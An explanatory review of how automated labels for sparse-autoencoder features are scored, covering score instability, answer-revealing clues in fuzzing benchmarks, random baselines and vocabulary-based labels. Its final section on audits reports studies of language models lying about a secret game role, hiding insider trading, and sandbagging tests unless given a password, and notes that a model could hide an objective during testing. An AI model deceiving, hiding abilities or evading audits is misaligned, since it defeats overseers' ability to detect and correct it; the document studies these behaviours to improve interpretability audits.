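The average detection score on Apertus-8B was 0.60 on all five samples, but the test's ICC was only 0.07. A stable average doesn't show that the test is reliable, because rises in some features' scores can cancel out falls in others. If three features score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 on one sample and 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6 on the next, the average is 0.6 both times, even though the best feature has become the worst.

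The researchers also compared the ten highest-scoring features from each pair of samples. They divided the number of features on both lists by the number on either list, then divided the result by what two random lists would give. For detection on Apertus-8B, this ratio was 0.99, so the best features on one sample were no more likely than any others to be among the best on another. When only the wording changed, the ratio for Pythia-160M was 43, meaning about nine of the ten features stayed the same. Unstable rankings mainly affect people who pick individual features by score, for example for an audit.

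A feature may behave differently in different kinds of text, so results from two corpora can disagree without either being wrong. For one Pythia-160M feature, the explanation based on the Pile was about bacteria and infection, while the one based on GitHub was about computer viruses. Their simulation scores were 0.87 and 0.79, and both could be right if the feature responds to infection in a broad sense. Differences between the Pile and C4 are less likely to arise this way, because both contain general web text. Even so, the researchers report that the top ten features for simulation overlapped no more than chance between these two, which they attribute to the choice of passages.

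They also compared these choices with the effect of the SAE's architecture, using three types of SAE for each model. On all four scores and both models, the choices of corpus, sample, explainer and wording together accounted for more variation than the architecture did. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the study's table attributes 50% of the variation to the sample, 38% to the corpus and 2% to the architecture. The largest share for architecture was 15%, for detection on Apertus-8B. (The percentages in the study's main text differ somewhat but lead to the same conclusion.)

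This doesn't mean that all SAE architectures are equally good. Features from different SAEs can't be paired, so the researchers could compare architectures only by their overall scores. The shares for the other choices seem to include increases and decreases in individual features' scores, many of which cancel out in an average. But if two papers report slightly different averages for two SAEs, the difference could easily come from their corpora or samples.

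### Scoring well without the explanation

Chen tested whether a simple rule could do well on public test sets without reading the explanation. This is possible if the program that builds the test items leaves clues to the answers in them. The ETH study couldn't have detected such a clue, because a clue present in every version of a test causes no variation between versions.

Neuronpedia stores the results of past fuzzing tests, including 1,001 runs on 500 random features of GPT-2 small. A typical run has 20 passages that activate the feature and five that don't. In an activating passage, the program marks only the tokens with at least 30% of the passage's highest activation. In an inactive passage, it marks random tokens. The number it marks is the average count of active tokens in the activating passages, including those below the 30% cutoff, rounded up.

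Suppose every activating passage has activations of 10, 2 and 1 on three tokens and 0 on the rest. The program would mark one token in each activating passage but three in each inactive one. In the real runs, it marked an average of 1.9 tokens per activating passage and 3.6 per inactive one.

Chen's rule is to answer "no" if a passage has exactly the number of marks that inactive passages receive, and "yes" otherwise. Its balanced accuracy was 0.969, while the language models that read the explanations averaged 0.838. The comparison unfairly favors the rule, because Chen supplies the number of marks that inactive passages receive. A second rule estimates this number as the highest count in the run. It scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models. On 27 runs for Gemma-2-2B, the first rule again scored much higher than the language models (0.981 to 0.794), but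 the second rule's lead could have been due to chance.

Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them by running the scoring code. The passages came out in the stored order every time, which is good evidence that the rebuilt marks are right too.

The position of the strongest activation is another clue. Neuronpedia cuts a window of 17 tokens around it, so 91% of the activating passages peak on the ninth token. Predicting 1 for the ninth token and 0 for all the others is therefore a good simulation of almost any feature. If the 20 activating passages were active only on that token, and all equally strongly, the prediction would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 80%, because the five inactive passages would be false alarms. The correlation would be about

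$$\sqrt{0.8\times 1}\approx 0.89$$

In the real data it averages 0.73, since other tokens are active too and the strengths vary. The text of the passages also helps. Chen trained a small model to predict which tokens were active from the passages alone, and it reached 83% of the score it got when trained with explanations.

Other test sets contain similar clues. By default, the current version of delphi always marks one particular position in inactive passages, although it doesn't centre its windows. A rule that checks only whether this position is unmarked scored 0.978. OpenAI's files for GPT-2 XL list each neuron's five top-activating excerpts first. Predicting 1 throughout those five and 0 elsewhere gives an average correlation of 0.227, which is higher than the 0.160 from GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 wasn't given the order of the excerpts, so it couldn't have used this clue.

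### Whether scorers use the clues

These rules show that a scorer could do well on the items without the explanation, but not that language models did. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted activating passages 24 percentage points less often when their centre token was unmarked, so it may have relied partly on position. For Llama 3.1 70B, the difference was four points and could be due to chance. Neither model seemed to use the number of marks.

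Chen then removed the clue by giving each inactive passage the marks of an activating one. Scores for the rules that look only at marks fell to about 0.5, as they must when both kinds of passage have the same pattern of marks. Llama's score changed by only 0.001.

Chen also tested whether the clues change which features score best. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text, scored 49 features on Neuronpedia's passages and on *natural windows*, which are 64-token stretches of web text. In half of these windows, the feature's strongest activation could fall anywhere in the window, and the other half came from random places.

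The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.73, and the test found no evidence that centring had reordered the features. However, the test may not be sensitive enough to detect reordering. When Chen deliberately added a clue to the natural text, the scores rose but the ranking barely changed, so there was little reordering to detect. Jev's scores were lower on natural windows (0.331) than on Neuronpedia's passages (0.478). In a follow-up experiment, the difference was due to the length of the windows, not to centring.

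Chen concludes that the level of a score on these public items is weak evidence about the explanation, but that published rankings of features and SAEs have not been shown to be wrong. In one published comparison, Paulo and colleagues reported a fuzzing score 0.03 higher for a large SAE on Gemma-2-9B than for a smaller one. The mark-counting rule scored 0.028 *lower* on the large one, so a scorer that counted marks would have made the reported difference smaller.

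The natural windows also provide the best evidence that explanations contain real information. Jev's average correlation was 0.331 using the real explanations and 0.013 when Chen shuffled them so that each feature was tested with another feature's explanation. Always predicting the centre token gave 0.003. An open Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 with real explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones. Since the passages were the same each time, both models must have used the explanations.

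### Random networks and random directions

An explanation can predict a feature's activity well even if the feature has nothing to do with what the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. The fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model and were further apart for smaller ones. In a control, the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell to near chance.

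The control helps to explain the result. In an ordinary random network, the token "the" enters as the same vector every time, so an SAE can find a feature that is active on "the". An explainer that labels it as the word "the" is right, and the label deserves its high score. To measure how common such simple features are, Heap and colleagues calculated the *entropy* of each feature's activity:

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\ln p_t$$

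Here *p*ₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token *t* in its top examples. The entropy is 0 if the feature is active on a single token and about 2.1 if its activity is spread evenly over eight tokens. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later features respond to more abstract things. In the random networks, it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way. Fuzzing scores didn't reflect the difference, because a correct label for a trivial feature scores as well as a correct label for an abstract one.

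Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the trained language model but restricted the SAE in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). In one version, each decoder vector had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. GPT-4o mini explained 200 features and then did a detection test on 100 new passages for each. Its accuracy was 88% for the restricted SAE and 90% for an ordinary one. These figures come from a single run on Gemma-2-2B.

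The result doesn't mean that explanations work equally well for random features. The explanations describe when a feature is active, which depends on the encoder, and the restricted SAE could train its encoder freely. Its decoder vectors also had more freedom than a similarity of 0.8 suggests. If *r* is the random starting direction and *u* is a meaningful direction at right angles to it, the SAE could learn

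$$d=0.8\,r+0.6\,u$$

This vector satisfies the restriction and still has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the meaningful direction. Scores did fall when Korznikov and colleagues instead fixed the *encoder* vectors at random values, which prevented training from changing what each feature responds to. Only about 30% of the features then scored above 0.7.

They also compared the images that activate features in trained SAEs for CLIP with those that activate features in SAEs with random weights. Some trained features showed clearer concepts, but in two of the four layers many were ambiguous, and the difference from random features wasn't always clear.

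Neither study shows that the labels of ordinary SAE features are wrong, and both teams present their results as criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general. But a high average score doesn't prove that an SAE has found the concepts a model learned. Successful predictions don't show that the model uses a direction for anything, and neither do the shared themes that Bolukbasi and colleagues found for random directions.

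### Controls for future tests

Chen proposes that a score should count as evidence about an explanation only if it passes two comparisons. Let *S* be the best score that any of a set of explanation-free rules, chosen in advance, achieves on the same items. Then the scorer must do better than *S* with the real explanation *e*, and no better than *S* with a shuffled explanation *e*′:

$$\mathrm{score}(e)>S\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{score}(e')\le S$$

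The language models fail the first comparison on Neuronpedia's fuzzing items, scoring 0.838 against 0.969. Jev's scores on natural windows pass both comparisons, because the best rule that predicts the same position for every feature scored 0.015. Jev also did better than a rule that scored 0.166 using each window's true average activation, but that lead was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Chen also recommends cutting windows at random positions and marking inactive passages in the same pattern as active ones, which removes the clues before scoring starts.

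Comparing an explanation with a shuffled one is a fairly weak test. The shuffled explanation comes from a random feature and is usually about something completely different, so even a label that is much too broad will score higher. For a feature that is active on "don't stop", the label *the word "stop"* would easily beat a label about Arabic script. Swapping explanations between features with similar labels would be a stricter test, because the scorer would need the details to tell them apart.

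Heap and colleagues recommend routinely running the same tests on a random network as a baseline, and Korznikov and colleagues offer their restricted SAEs as another. An SAE that scores well above these baselines provides better evidence that its features reflect something learned.

To deal with unstable scores, the ETH researchers suggest repeating the test on several random samples and reporting the ICC, the overlap between the top features, or both. They treat an ICC below 0.5, or an overlap less than twice what chance would give, as a warning. Repeated samples can also make a score more reliable, because the errors partly cancel when one averages them. If the errors are independent, a standard formula gives the reliability of an average over *k* samples:

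$$\mathrm{ICC}_k=\frac{k\,\mathrm{ICC}}{1+(k-1)\,\mathrm{ICC}}$$

Detection scores on Pythia-160M had an ICC of 0.18 across samples. Averaging five samples would raise it to 0.52, and reaching 0.75 would take 14 samples, which requires about 14 times as much computation. Simulation scores in the same study had an ICC of about zero, so averaging more samples would hardly help.

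## Vocabulary labels and example-based labels tested on the same features

Most explanation scores measure how well a label describes what activates a feature, which favours labels written from activating examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving about 12,000 features in four language models both vocabulary and example-based labels, and also testing what each feature does to the output.

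### One test for each side

They drew 40 random features per layer from each of several SAEs for Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and GPT-2 small. Some of these SAEs decompose the *residual stream*, the running total that every layer adds to, and others decompose the output of one layer's *MLP*, its block of neurons. For Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, the chat version, they used 80 neurons per layer instead of SAE features.

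Every feature received an example-based label, a VocabProj label (from the tokens the feature's vector promotes and suppresses) and a TokenChange label (from the tokens whose scores change when the feature is clamped). Most of the example-based labels came from Neuronpedia. The researchers wrote their own for 1,080 features, and these passed the input test about as often as Neuronpedia's (48% versus 46%).

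The *input test* is a form of generation test. Gemini 1.5 Pro writes five sentences that fit a label and five unrelated ones. Each sentence counts by its most active token, and the label passes if the first five have the higher average:

$$\bar a_{\mathrm{label}}>\bar a_{\mathrm{neutral}}$$

For the *output test*, the researchers hold the feature at four values, two positive and two negative, and the model continues three neutral openings, such as "I think", at each value, giving 12 short texts. They produce two more sets by steering with two random features, and GPT-4o mini picks the set that best fits the label. One feature was labelled as urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions. Its positive values produced text about a contagious epidemic, a public health emergency and worms invading a barn. Its negative values produced text about films and software, so half of the set was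 of little use for matching it to the label.

Guessing gives a score of one third on the output test. If the judge recognises the right set for a share *k* of the features and guesses for the rest, the score *s* is

$$s=k+\frac{1-k}{3}\qquad\text{so}\qquad k=\frac{3s-1}{2}$$

A score of 50% therefore means that the labels helped with only a quarter of the features.

### Results on both tests

The table gives the percentage of labels that passed, averaged over layers, with margins of error between one and three points. For the combined labels, the explainer received the activating examples and both token lists.

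| Features | Input: examples | Input: VocabProj | Input: TokenChange | Input: combined | Output: examples | Output: VocabProj | Output: TokenChange | Output: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, residual SAEs | 56.6 | 50.1 | 44.7 | 66.6 | 49.2 | 56.5 | 54.9 | 64.9 |
| Gemma-2, MLP SAEs | 50.4 | 20.9 | 22.3 | 55.7 | 35.1 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 48.7 |
| Llama-3.1, residual SAEs | 30.3 | 18.2 | 21.4 | 36.0 | 71.8 | 64.2 | 72.0 | 71.2 |
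| Llama-3.1, MLP SAEs | 56.4 | 20.2 | 25.4 | 62.7 | 49.6 | 48.2 | 53.1 | 51.6 |
| GPT-2, residual SAEs | 44.4 | 23.7 | 25.4 | 60.4 | 44.1 | 42.8 | 43.4 | 47.2 |
| GPT-2, MLP SAEs | 39.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 50.2 | 34.0 | 38.3 | 36.5 | 37.1 |
| Llama-3.1 Instruct, neurons | 85.6 | 71.2 | 74.0 | 86.2 | 36.9 | 45.8 | 43.8 | 41.8 |

On the input test, example-based labels beat VocabProj in every row, by between 6 and 36 points. On the output test, VocabProj has a clear lead only for Gemma-2's residual-stream features and the Instruct neurons. For those neurons, the formula above gives a *k* of 5% for example-based labels and 19% for VocabProj, so neither kind of label usually helped the judge much. For residual-stream features in Llama-3.1, example-based labels beat VocabProj by 71.8% to 64.2% and tied with TokenChange, although Gur-Arieh and colleagues write in their summary that the vocabulary methods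 did better on the output test across all models and feature types.

The input scores of neurons and SAE features aren't comparable. A neuron is nearly always active to some degree, so even a meaningless label should pass about half the time. An SAE feature is inactive on most text, and if none of the ten sentences activates it, the average activations tie at zero and the label fails. This makes VocabProj's 71.2% on neurons less impressive than it looks and its 50.1% on Gemma-2's residual-stream features more impressive.

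The pass mark is also low for SAE features, because one weakly activating sentence out of five can be enough. Suppose that a poor label produces sentences that each have a 20% chance of activating the feature, and that neutral sentences never do. The label then passes with probability

$$1-0.8^5\approx 0.67$$

Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that a yes-or-no result may oversimplify a feature's behaviour. Such results can still be used to compare averages over thousands of features, but a pass gives little information about any one label.

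They also describe the output test as fairly noisy. Stronger steering on 800 features gave similar results, but more of the text degenerated into repetition, such as "purchase" over and over. Six graduate students who rated labels for 100 Gemma-2 features also preferred example-based labels for inputs, VocabProj for outputs and combined labels for both. VocabProj's lead on outputs was smaller than expected, perhaps because people find it hard to spot subtle changes across many texts.

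### Why the layer matters

The residual-stream features were easier to recognise from steered text than the MLP features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a single MLP changes the residual stream only gradually, which makes its features harder to steer with.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) helps explain why VocabProj describes a feature's effects better in later layers. Liu and Deng called a feature's token list coherent if its top ten tokens are spelled alike and have similar vectors, and a few tokens stand out from the rest. In Gemma-2, the share of features with coherent lists was high in the first and last layers and lower in between, with an average of about 25%. In Llama-3.1 8B, it was near zero in the early layers and over 50% in the last.

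Liu and Deng found the reverse pattern when they compared the *encoder* vectors with Llama's input token embeddings. Many early features had coherent lists, but almost none did after the first third of the layers. The two models differ because Gemma-2 uses the same matrix for input and output tokens, while Llama uses two separate ones. An early Llama feature may therefore correspond clearly to the current input word even though its decoder vector promotes no recognisable word.

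VocabProj uses only the decoder vector, so it misses such features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried encoder vectors first, but on only 64 Llama features spread over all layers. The four variants scored between 14% and 27%, with overlapping margins of error. An average over layers could easily hide an advantage in the early ones. So some of VocabProj's poor input scores on Llama may come from the choice of vector rather than from vocabulary lookup in general.

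Liu and Deng's percentages depend on their cut-offs, which they set at the median of one layer in each model. The spelling criterion is also strict. A list with "week", "day" and "month" would probably fail it, even though that list is easy to label.

### When the two labels disagree

Gur-Arieh and colleagues manually compared the example-based and VocabProj labels of 100 random Gemma-2 features, half from the residual stream and half from MLPs. The labels below are shortened.

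| Relation | Share | Example-based label | VocabProj label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | Genres of storytelling, such as horror, drama and fantasy | Themes and genres in storytelling, especially horror and suspense |
| Complementary | 23% | Political events and milestones | Measurements of time, such as days, weeks and months |
| VocabProj more abstract | 23% | Bird species and wildlife activities | Birdwatching and ornithology |
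| Unrelated | 13% | Notable locations, organisations or events | Self-reflection, purpose and generalisation |

A blog version of the study, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, explains the complementary pair of labels. The feature is most active on words such as "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral", and it promotes "week", "day" and "year". Together, these words suggest that it helps complete phrases such as "election year" and "inauguration day". One label correctly describes what activates the feature, and the other what it promotes, as with the feature that responds to business competition and promotes the idea of war.

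The line between the categories isn't sharp. Birdwatching is hardly more abstract than birds, and the supposedly unrelated pair may be connected. TokenChange's label for that feature mentions the term "general", so the feature could be active on organisations and promote "General", as in "General Assembly". The VocabProj label would then be a poor interpretation of a useful token list. The published labels aren't enough to tell whether this is the case.

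With 100 features, the true share of unrelated pairs could be anywhere from about 7% to 21%. The comparison covered only labels that had passed both tests, which probably makes agreement look more common than it is. The unrelated pairs also suggest that two labels with nothing obvious in common can both pass.

### Combining the evidence

If many features have different input and output sides, a label that covers both should do better, and it usually did. For Gemma-2's residual-stream features, combined labels scored 10 points higher than example-based labels on the input test and 8 points higher than VocabProj on the output test. But for the Instruct neurons, combined labels gained almost nothing on the input test and did slightly worse than VocabProj on the output test. The highest input score for these neurons was 89.8%, from labels that Transluce selected by simulation score.

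It isn't clear why information about the output improves the input score so much. One possible reason is that Gemma-2 uses the same matrix to read and write tokens, so the tokens a feature promotes may often resemble those that activate it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also point out that a longer label gives the sentence writer more chances to include something that activates the feature. One such match can be enough to pass, so some of the gain may come from the label's length rather than its accuracy.

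They also tried joining the three finished labels. The joined labels usually scored highest on the output test, with 66.9% for Gemma-2's residual-stream features, but did badly on the input test. For Gemma-2's MLP features, they scored 31.6% on the input test, while the example-based label alone scored 50.4%. This may be because the request to Gemini allowed the sentences to cover only part of the label, so Gemini could write all five about words that the feature promotes but doesn't respond to. Separate fields for inputs and outputs would avoid this confusion if each test used only the relevant field.

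Using a language model to merge the three labels into one smooth description gave worse results than either approach. The vocabulary methods and the combinations were also sensitive to the prompt's wording, so small differences between them may disappear if the prompt is reworded.

### Inputs for features that looked dead

Example-based labelling needs an activating example, but a token list can suggest text that might activate a feature. The vocabulary methods used this approach to activate 62% of the residual-stream features and 9.1% of the MLP features tested, none of which had recorded activity on Neuronpedia. One of the features activated this way, in layer 23 of Gemma-2 2B, had a VocabProj label about gaming, players and game mechanics. A line about player agency and branching narratives activated it, and steering with it made the model write about games.

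Few successful prompts were this meaningful. A sentence written from the label worked for only 12% of the revived features, and a single token from the lists was enough for most. The study didn't test the same number of randomly chosen tokens, so it doesn't show how much the lists helped.

Some of these features may be rare. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that Neuronpedia's sample contains 25,000 passages of 128 tokens, or 3.2 million tokens. A feature that is active on one token in ten million has about a 73% chance of never appearing in such a sample. Searching a larger corpus would also find it, but would take much more computation.

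### What each method costs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that labeling every MLP neuron in Gemma-2 2B takes 3.9 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations with the example-based method and 2.8 × 10¹⁴ with VocabProj, about 140 times fewer. They put the gap at seven to eight orders of magnitude for a corpus the size of the Pile. These figures leave out the explainer's computation, which both methods need because the explainer writes a label for every feature. The difference also matters less for models whose activating examples are already on Neuronpedia.

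The estimate for TokenChange, 9.9 × 10¹³, is even lower than VocabProj's, but it seems to leave out most of the work. Running the model over 3.2 million tokens for 3.9 × 10¹⁶ operations comes to about 1.2 × 10¹⁰ per token. TokenChange uses 32 passages of 32 tokens, so a single run costs

$$1{,}024\times 1.2\times10^{10}\approx 1.2\times 10^{13}$$

The published figure covers about eight such runs, but each feature needs its own run because the researchers clamp one feature at a time. For a dictionary of 16,000 features, the total is about 2 × 10¹⁷, or five times the compute of the example-based method, which records all features in the same pass. Starting each run at the feature's own layer would save part of this. TokenChange therefore takes little compute for a few hundred features that someone wants to steer with, while VocabProj is the better choice for a first pass over a whole dictionary.

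### Well-scored explanations and causal roles

Earlier evidence had cast doubt on whether a high-scoring explanation identifies what a neuron does. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of OpenAI's explanations for GPT-2 XL, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8. They had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fit each explanation and put them into sentences. Only 64% of these activated the neuron, and the explanations covered only 50% of the text that did. A neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" and also in a sentence about Philadelphia, but not on "Thursday".

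Huang and colleagues next tested whether the neurons carry the concepts in their explanations. Suppose a model correctly completes "The year after 2023 is", and we then replace a neuron's activation with its value for "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001. The researchers did this with groups of neurons on tasks about numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. Neurons whose explanations mentioned the right concept changed the answers about as often as randomly chosen ones, except on tasks about numbers.

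Activations can still be useful for finding causes. When Huang and colleagues instead chose neurons whose activity closely tracked the relevant words, the swaps worked much better. In the first layer, the best 20% of neurons accounted for 80% of the effect. The activations therefore contained the necessary information, and much of it was lost when they were reduced to a short explanation. Huang and colleagues also never found a task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer, so a swap may fail because the concept is spread over hundreds of neurons rather than because the label is wrong.

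Similar gaps have appeared for SAE features, although SAEs are supposed to reduce that problem. Arad and colleagues note that Paulo and colleagues found a weak negative correlation between how well explanations scored and the features' causal roles. Their own results show that checking the output side can improve steering. On AxBench, a steering benchmark, SAE features in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B scored 0.293. When Arad and colleagues kept only features that strongly promoted their own top tokens, the score rose to 0.546. In layer 31, it rose from 0.387 to 0.470. They describe the improvement as nearly threefold, but that compares their results with lower scores from the benchmark's creators. Compared with their own unfiltered runs, the gains were 1.9-fold and 1.2-fold. Asking the model for the concept in the prompt scored over 1.07.

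Token lists do better in a more direct test. Liu and Deng switched off features with coherent lists on the text that activated them most, then measured the change in the score of each feature's top token. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the model and layer. For comparison features that were active at the same position but had no coherent list, the medians were 0.02 to 0.13. A coherent list is good evidence that a feature affects its top token, at least in the contexts that activate the feature most.

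The effect may be different in other contexts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and recorded how every token's score changed. If Δᵢ is the list of changes in context *i*, the feature's consistency over *n* contexts is the average cosine similarity between pairs:

$$C=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq k}\cos(\Delta_i,\Delta_k)$$

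*C* is 1 if removing the feature always changes the scores in the same proportions, and near 0 if the changes have nothing in common. Few features had one consistent effect. Features involved in recalling a city's country often had a small set of related effects, while those involved in copying words or applying rules from the prompt mostly had effects with no simple pattern.

These features can still be important. In one task, the prompt assigns arbitrary answers to trigger words, and the model has to give the right one. Removing nine features together lowered accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing nine similarly active ones left it at 94%. The word such a feature promotes depends on the prompt, so no fixed list of tokens can describe it. TokenChange would also work poorly, because it averages over unrelated passages and the different effects would tend to cancel out. The label has to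 describe the feature's operation, such as "gives the answer that the prompt has assigned to these words".

The result also depends on the kind of intervention. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) points out that a score used to find features doesn't measure how much a particular edit will change the output. Swapping a neuron's value tests whether it carries information from the prompt, while steering it on a neutral opening tests what it can add without that information. A feature that helps the model read numbers could pass the first test and fail the second.

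Some effects don't show up directly as words. Liu and Deng found features that mainly influence which positions the next layer attends to. Removing one of these changed the attention pattern at its position a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a comparison feature, depending on the model and layer. An explainer that receives only activating sentences and promoted tokens has no direct evidence of this role.

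## How wrong labels change the conclusions of an audit

An *audit* examines a model for unwanted behaviour or hidden aims. An auditor with a labelled dictionary can search its labels for a word such as "deception", read the labels of the features that become active when the model runs, or steer a labelled feature to test whether it causes the behaviour. Different labelling errors matter for each method.

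Searching for features by label misses relevant ones whose labels use other words and returns irrelevant ones whose labels wrongly contain the search term. When an auditor reads the labels of active features, a label that is too broad causes false alarms, and a feature with low sensitivity is inactive on some of the text its label describes. Steering depends on how a feature affects the model's output, which most labels leave out because they come from activating examples. If an auditor suppresses a feature labelled "deception" and the model still lies, the feature may only detect text about deception.

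### Searching for a rare concept

Suppose a dictionary has 65,536 features, and 20 of them concern deception. The labels mention deception for 70% of those 20, and wrongly mention it for 0.1% of the rest. A search for the word finds 14 relevant features and about 66 irrelevant ones, so only 18% of the results are right. With *N* features, *D* relevant ones, a share *r* of them found and a false-label rate *f*,

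$$\text{share right}=\frac{rD}{rD+f(N-D)}=\frac{14}{14+65.5}\approx 0.18$$

A 0.1% rate of false deception labels is compatible with many wrong labels overall, because few mistakes involve deception. If 38% of all labels were wrong, as in Parkhamchuk and Payne's sample, only one in 380 of those wrong labels would have to mention deception to produce that rate. For half of the results to be right, the rate of false deception labels would have to fall to about one in 4,700. With a dictionary of 16,384 features and the same 20 relevant ones, 46% of the results would be right even at the 0.1% rate.

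The irrelevant results mostly add reading time. At ten minutes per feature, an auditor could read the examples for all 80 in about 13 hours. The six relevant features that the search missed are a bigger problem, because nothing in the results shows that they exist. Additional searches for "lying", "concealment" and "betrayal" may find some of them, but they also return more irrelevant features.

An auditor who skips the reading and monitors all 80 features will get many false alarms. If each of the 66 irrelevant features is active in 1% of honest conversations, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is active in a given conversation is

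$$1-0.99^{66}\approx 0.48$$

### When no deception feature is active

Suppose instead that an auditor questions a model and none of the features labelled "deception" becomes active. How reassuring this is depends on *q*, the probability that a lie would have activated at least one of them. Ignoring false alarms, the features are always inactive if the model is honest, and inactive with probability 1 − *q* if it is lying. By Bayes' rule,

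$$\text{odds of lying after}=(1-q)\times\text{odds of lying before}$$

For *q* to be high, the dictionary must contain a feature for this kind of lie, the label must mention deception, and the feature must be active on this particular lie. If these have probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8, *q* is about 0.45. An auditor who thought there was a 30% chance that the model was lying should lower it to 19%. If the probability that the label mentions deception is only 0.2, *q* is 0.13 and the estimate falls only to 27%.

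Having several relevant features helps an audit less when their labels tend to be wrong together. If a lie activates three features and each has a 30% chance of being mislabeled, the chance that all three are mislabeled is 2.7% if the errors are independent. The real chance is probably higher, because the same explainer usually labels all three from the same corpus. If that corpus contains news reports about fraud but few first-person lies, all three labels may be wrong for the same reason.

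Tests of behaviour have a similar weakness. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that a model that hides an objective during testing can produce the same record as a model that never had one. They think evidence from inside the model is necessary to verify such safety claims but not yet sufficient. They recommend several kinds, including linear probes (simple classifiers trained on activations from known examples) and comparisons of a model before and after training, neither of which requires automatic feature labels.

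### Lies that left the deception features inactive

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested features labelled as deception-related on models that were lying. They adapted a party game in which one player secretly leads one side and wins by being elected president. The prompt gives the model this role, describes five invented rounds of play, then has the other players ask directly which side it is on. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

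For Gemma 2, they used Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs, and checked features whose automatic labels mentioned deception. The features labelled "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most of the lies. Only one feature, labelled as secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. The results were similar for some examples in which a simulated stockbroker concealed insider trading.

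These labels may well be accurate for the text they came from. A feature labelled "falsehoods in political speech" could respond to articles that accuse politicians of lying. A player who says "I am a Liberal" produces no such text, and a good lie looks like an honest statement. The auditor would then be wrong to take a label for *text about deception* to mean that *the model is deceiving someone*. The study doesn't settle whether this happened. DeLeeuw and colleagues report that the features were inactive in "most" examples but give no count, and an appendix describes two of the same features as "consistently flagged", which may refer only to the keyword search that found them.

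They also steered more than 100 hand-picked features in Llama 3.3 70B, including features labeled as deception, dishonesty, identity and concealment. The SAEs and labels came from the company Goodfire. Suppressing any single deception feature as far as the tool allowed did not stop the model from lying about its side. Suppressing a feature for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas, so the tool worked for at least one concrete topic.

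The labels were little help in finding the few exceptions. Maximising a feature labelled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" made the model confess in the style of a public apology, though the label doesn't suggest any link to honesty. The only feature that made the model lie on prompts where it otherwise told the truth was labelled "People falling for deception or trickery", which describes the victims. Suppressing three features together occasionally prevented the lie, but the text became barely coherent.

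The negative result may have occurred because the labels are wrong about how the features affect the output, because the lie depends on many features at once, or because the SAE has no feature for it. DeLeeuw and colleagues add that lying may be so closely tied to playing this game that removing one breaks the other. They ran few trials per model, and the prompt told the models to play ruthlessly to win, so the models were partly following instructions when they lied. The result doesn't show that SAEs can't detect deception, but an auditor who relied on these labels would have cleared a model that was plainly lying.

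The study also compared responses to 149 prompts about insider trading, using all the features instead of choosing some by label. The features' activity separated responses in which Llama made the trade from refusals. The features that differed most included ones labelled "Quantity fields in structured data" and "Trade execution code patterns". Searching the labels for "deception" or "fraud" would have missed these. However, they may reflect the trade itself, since a response that places an order contains quantities.

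### A refusal feature without refusals

Labels can also make an innocent model look suspicious. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied *sandbagging*, in which a model hides its abilities by doing badly on tests. A red team trained five models, some of which scored well only if the prompt contained a password. A blue team tried to identify which models were sandbagging without knowing how they had been trained. The blue team classified one of the five correctly at first, and two after it was allowed to train the models.

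The blue team didn't use SAEs because training one for each model would have taken too long. The red team had made the two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. After the game, when everyone knew the answers, the researchers applied Goodfire's SAE for the original Llama to both. The most active features included some labelled as programming errors, hedging and refusal. Such features were more common in Cedar and Oak than in the original Llama, which looks like a modest success for the labels.

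However, the original Llama's most active feature on the same tests was labelled "The assistant explaining why it cannot fulfil an unethical request". The tests contained no explicit refusals, and the feature was not among the top 20 on ordinary chat. Taylor and colleagues note that a blue team that saw this in an audited model might have taken it as evidence of sandbagging. The label could still be accurate, since one of the tests consists of hacking challenges and the feature might respond to requests that come close to being refused. But the label doesn't show that the model is withholding an answer.

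A feature labelled "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information" seemed more promising. Its activity rose more from ordinary chat to the tests in Cedar than in the original Llama or in Cedar with the password. But the rise was larger partly because the feature was less active than usual on Cedar's ordinary chat. For example, if it averaged 4 on the tests in both models, but 2 on ordinary chat in Cedar and 3 in the original, the rise would be twice as large in Cedar even though its activity on the tests was the same. The feature also correlated only weakly with the amount of sandbagging from test to test, and it wasn't among Cedar's most active features, so the blue team might never have looked at it.

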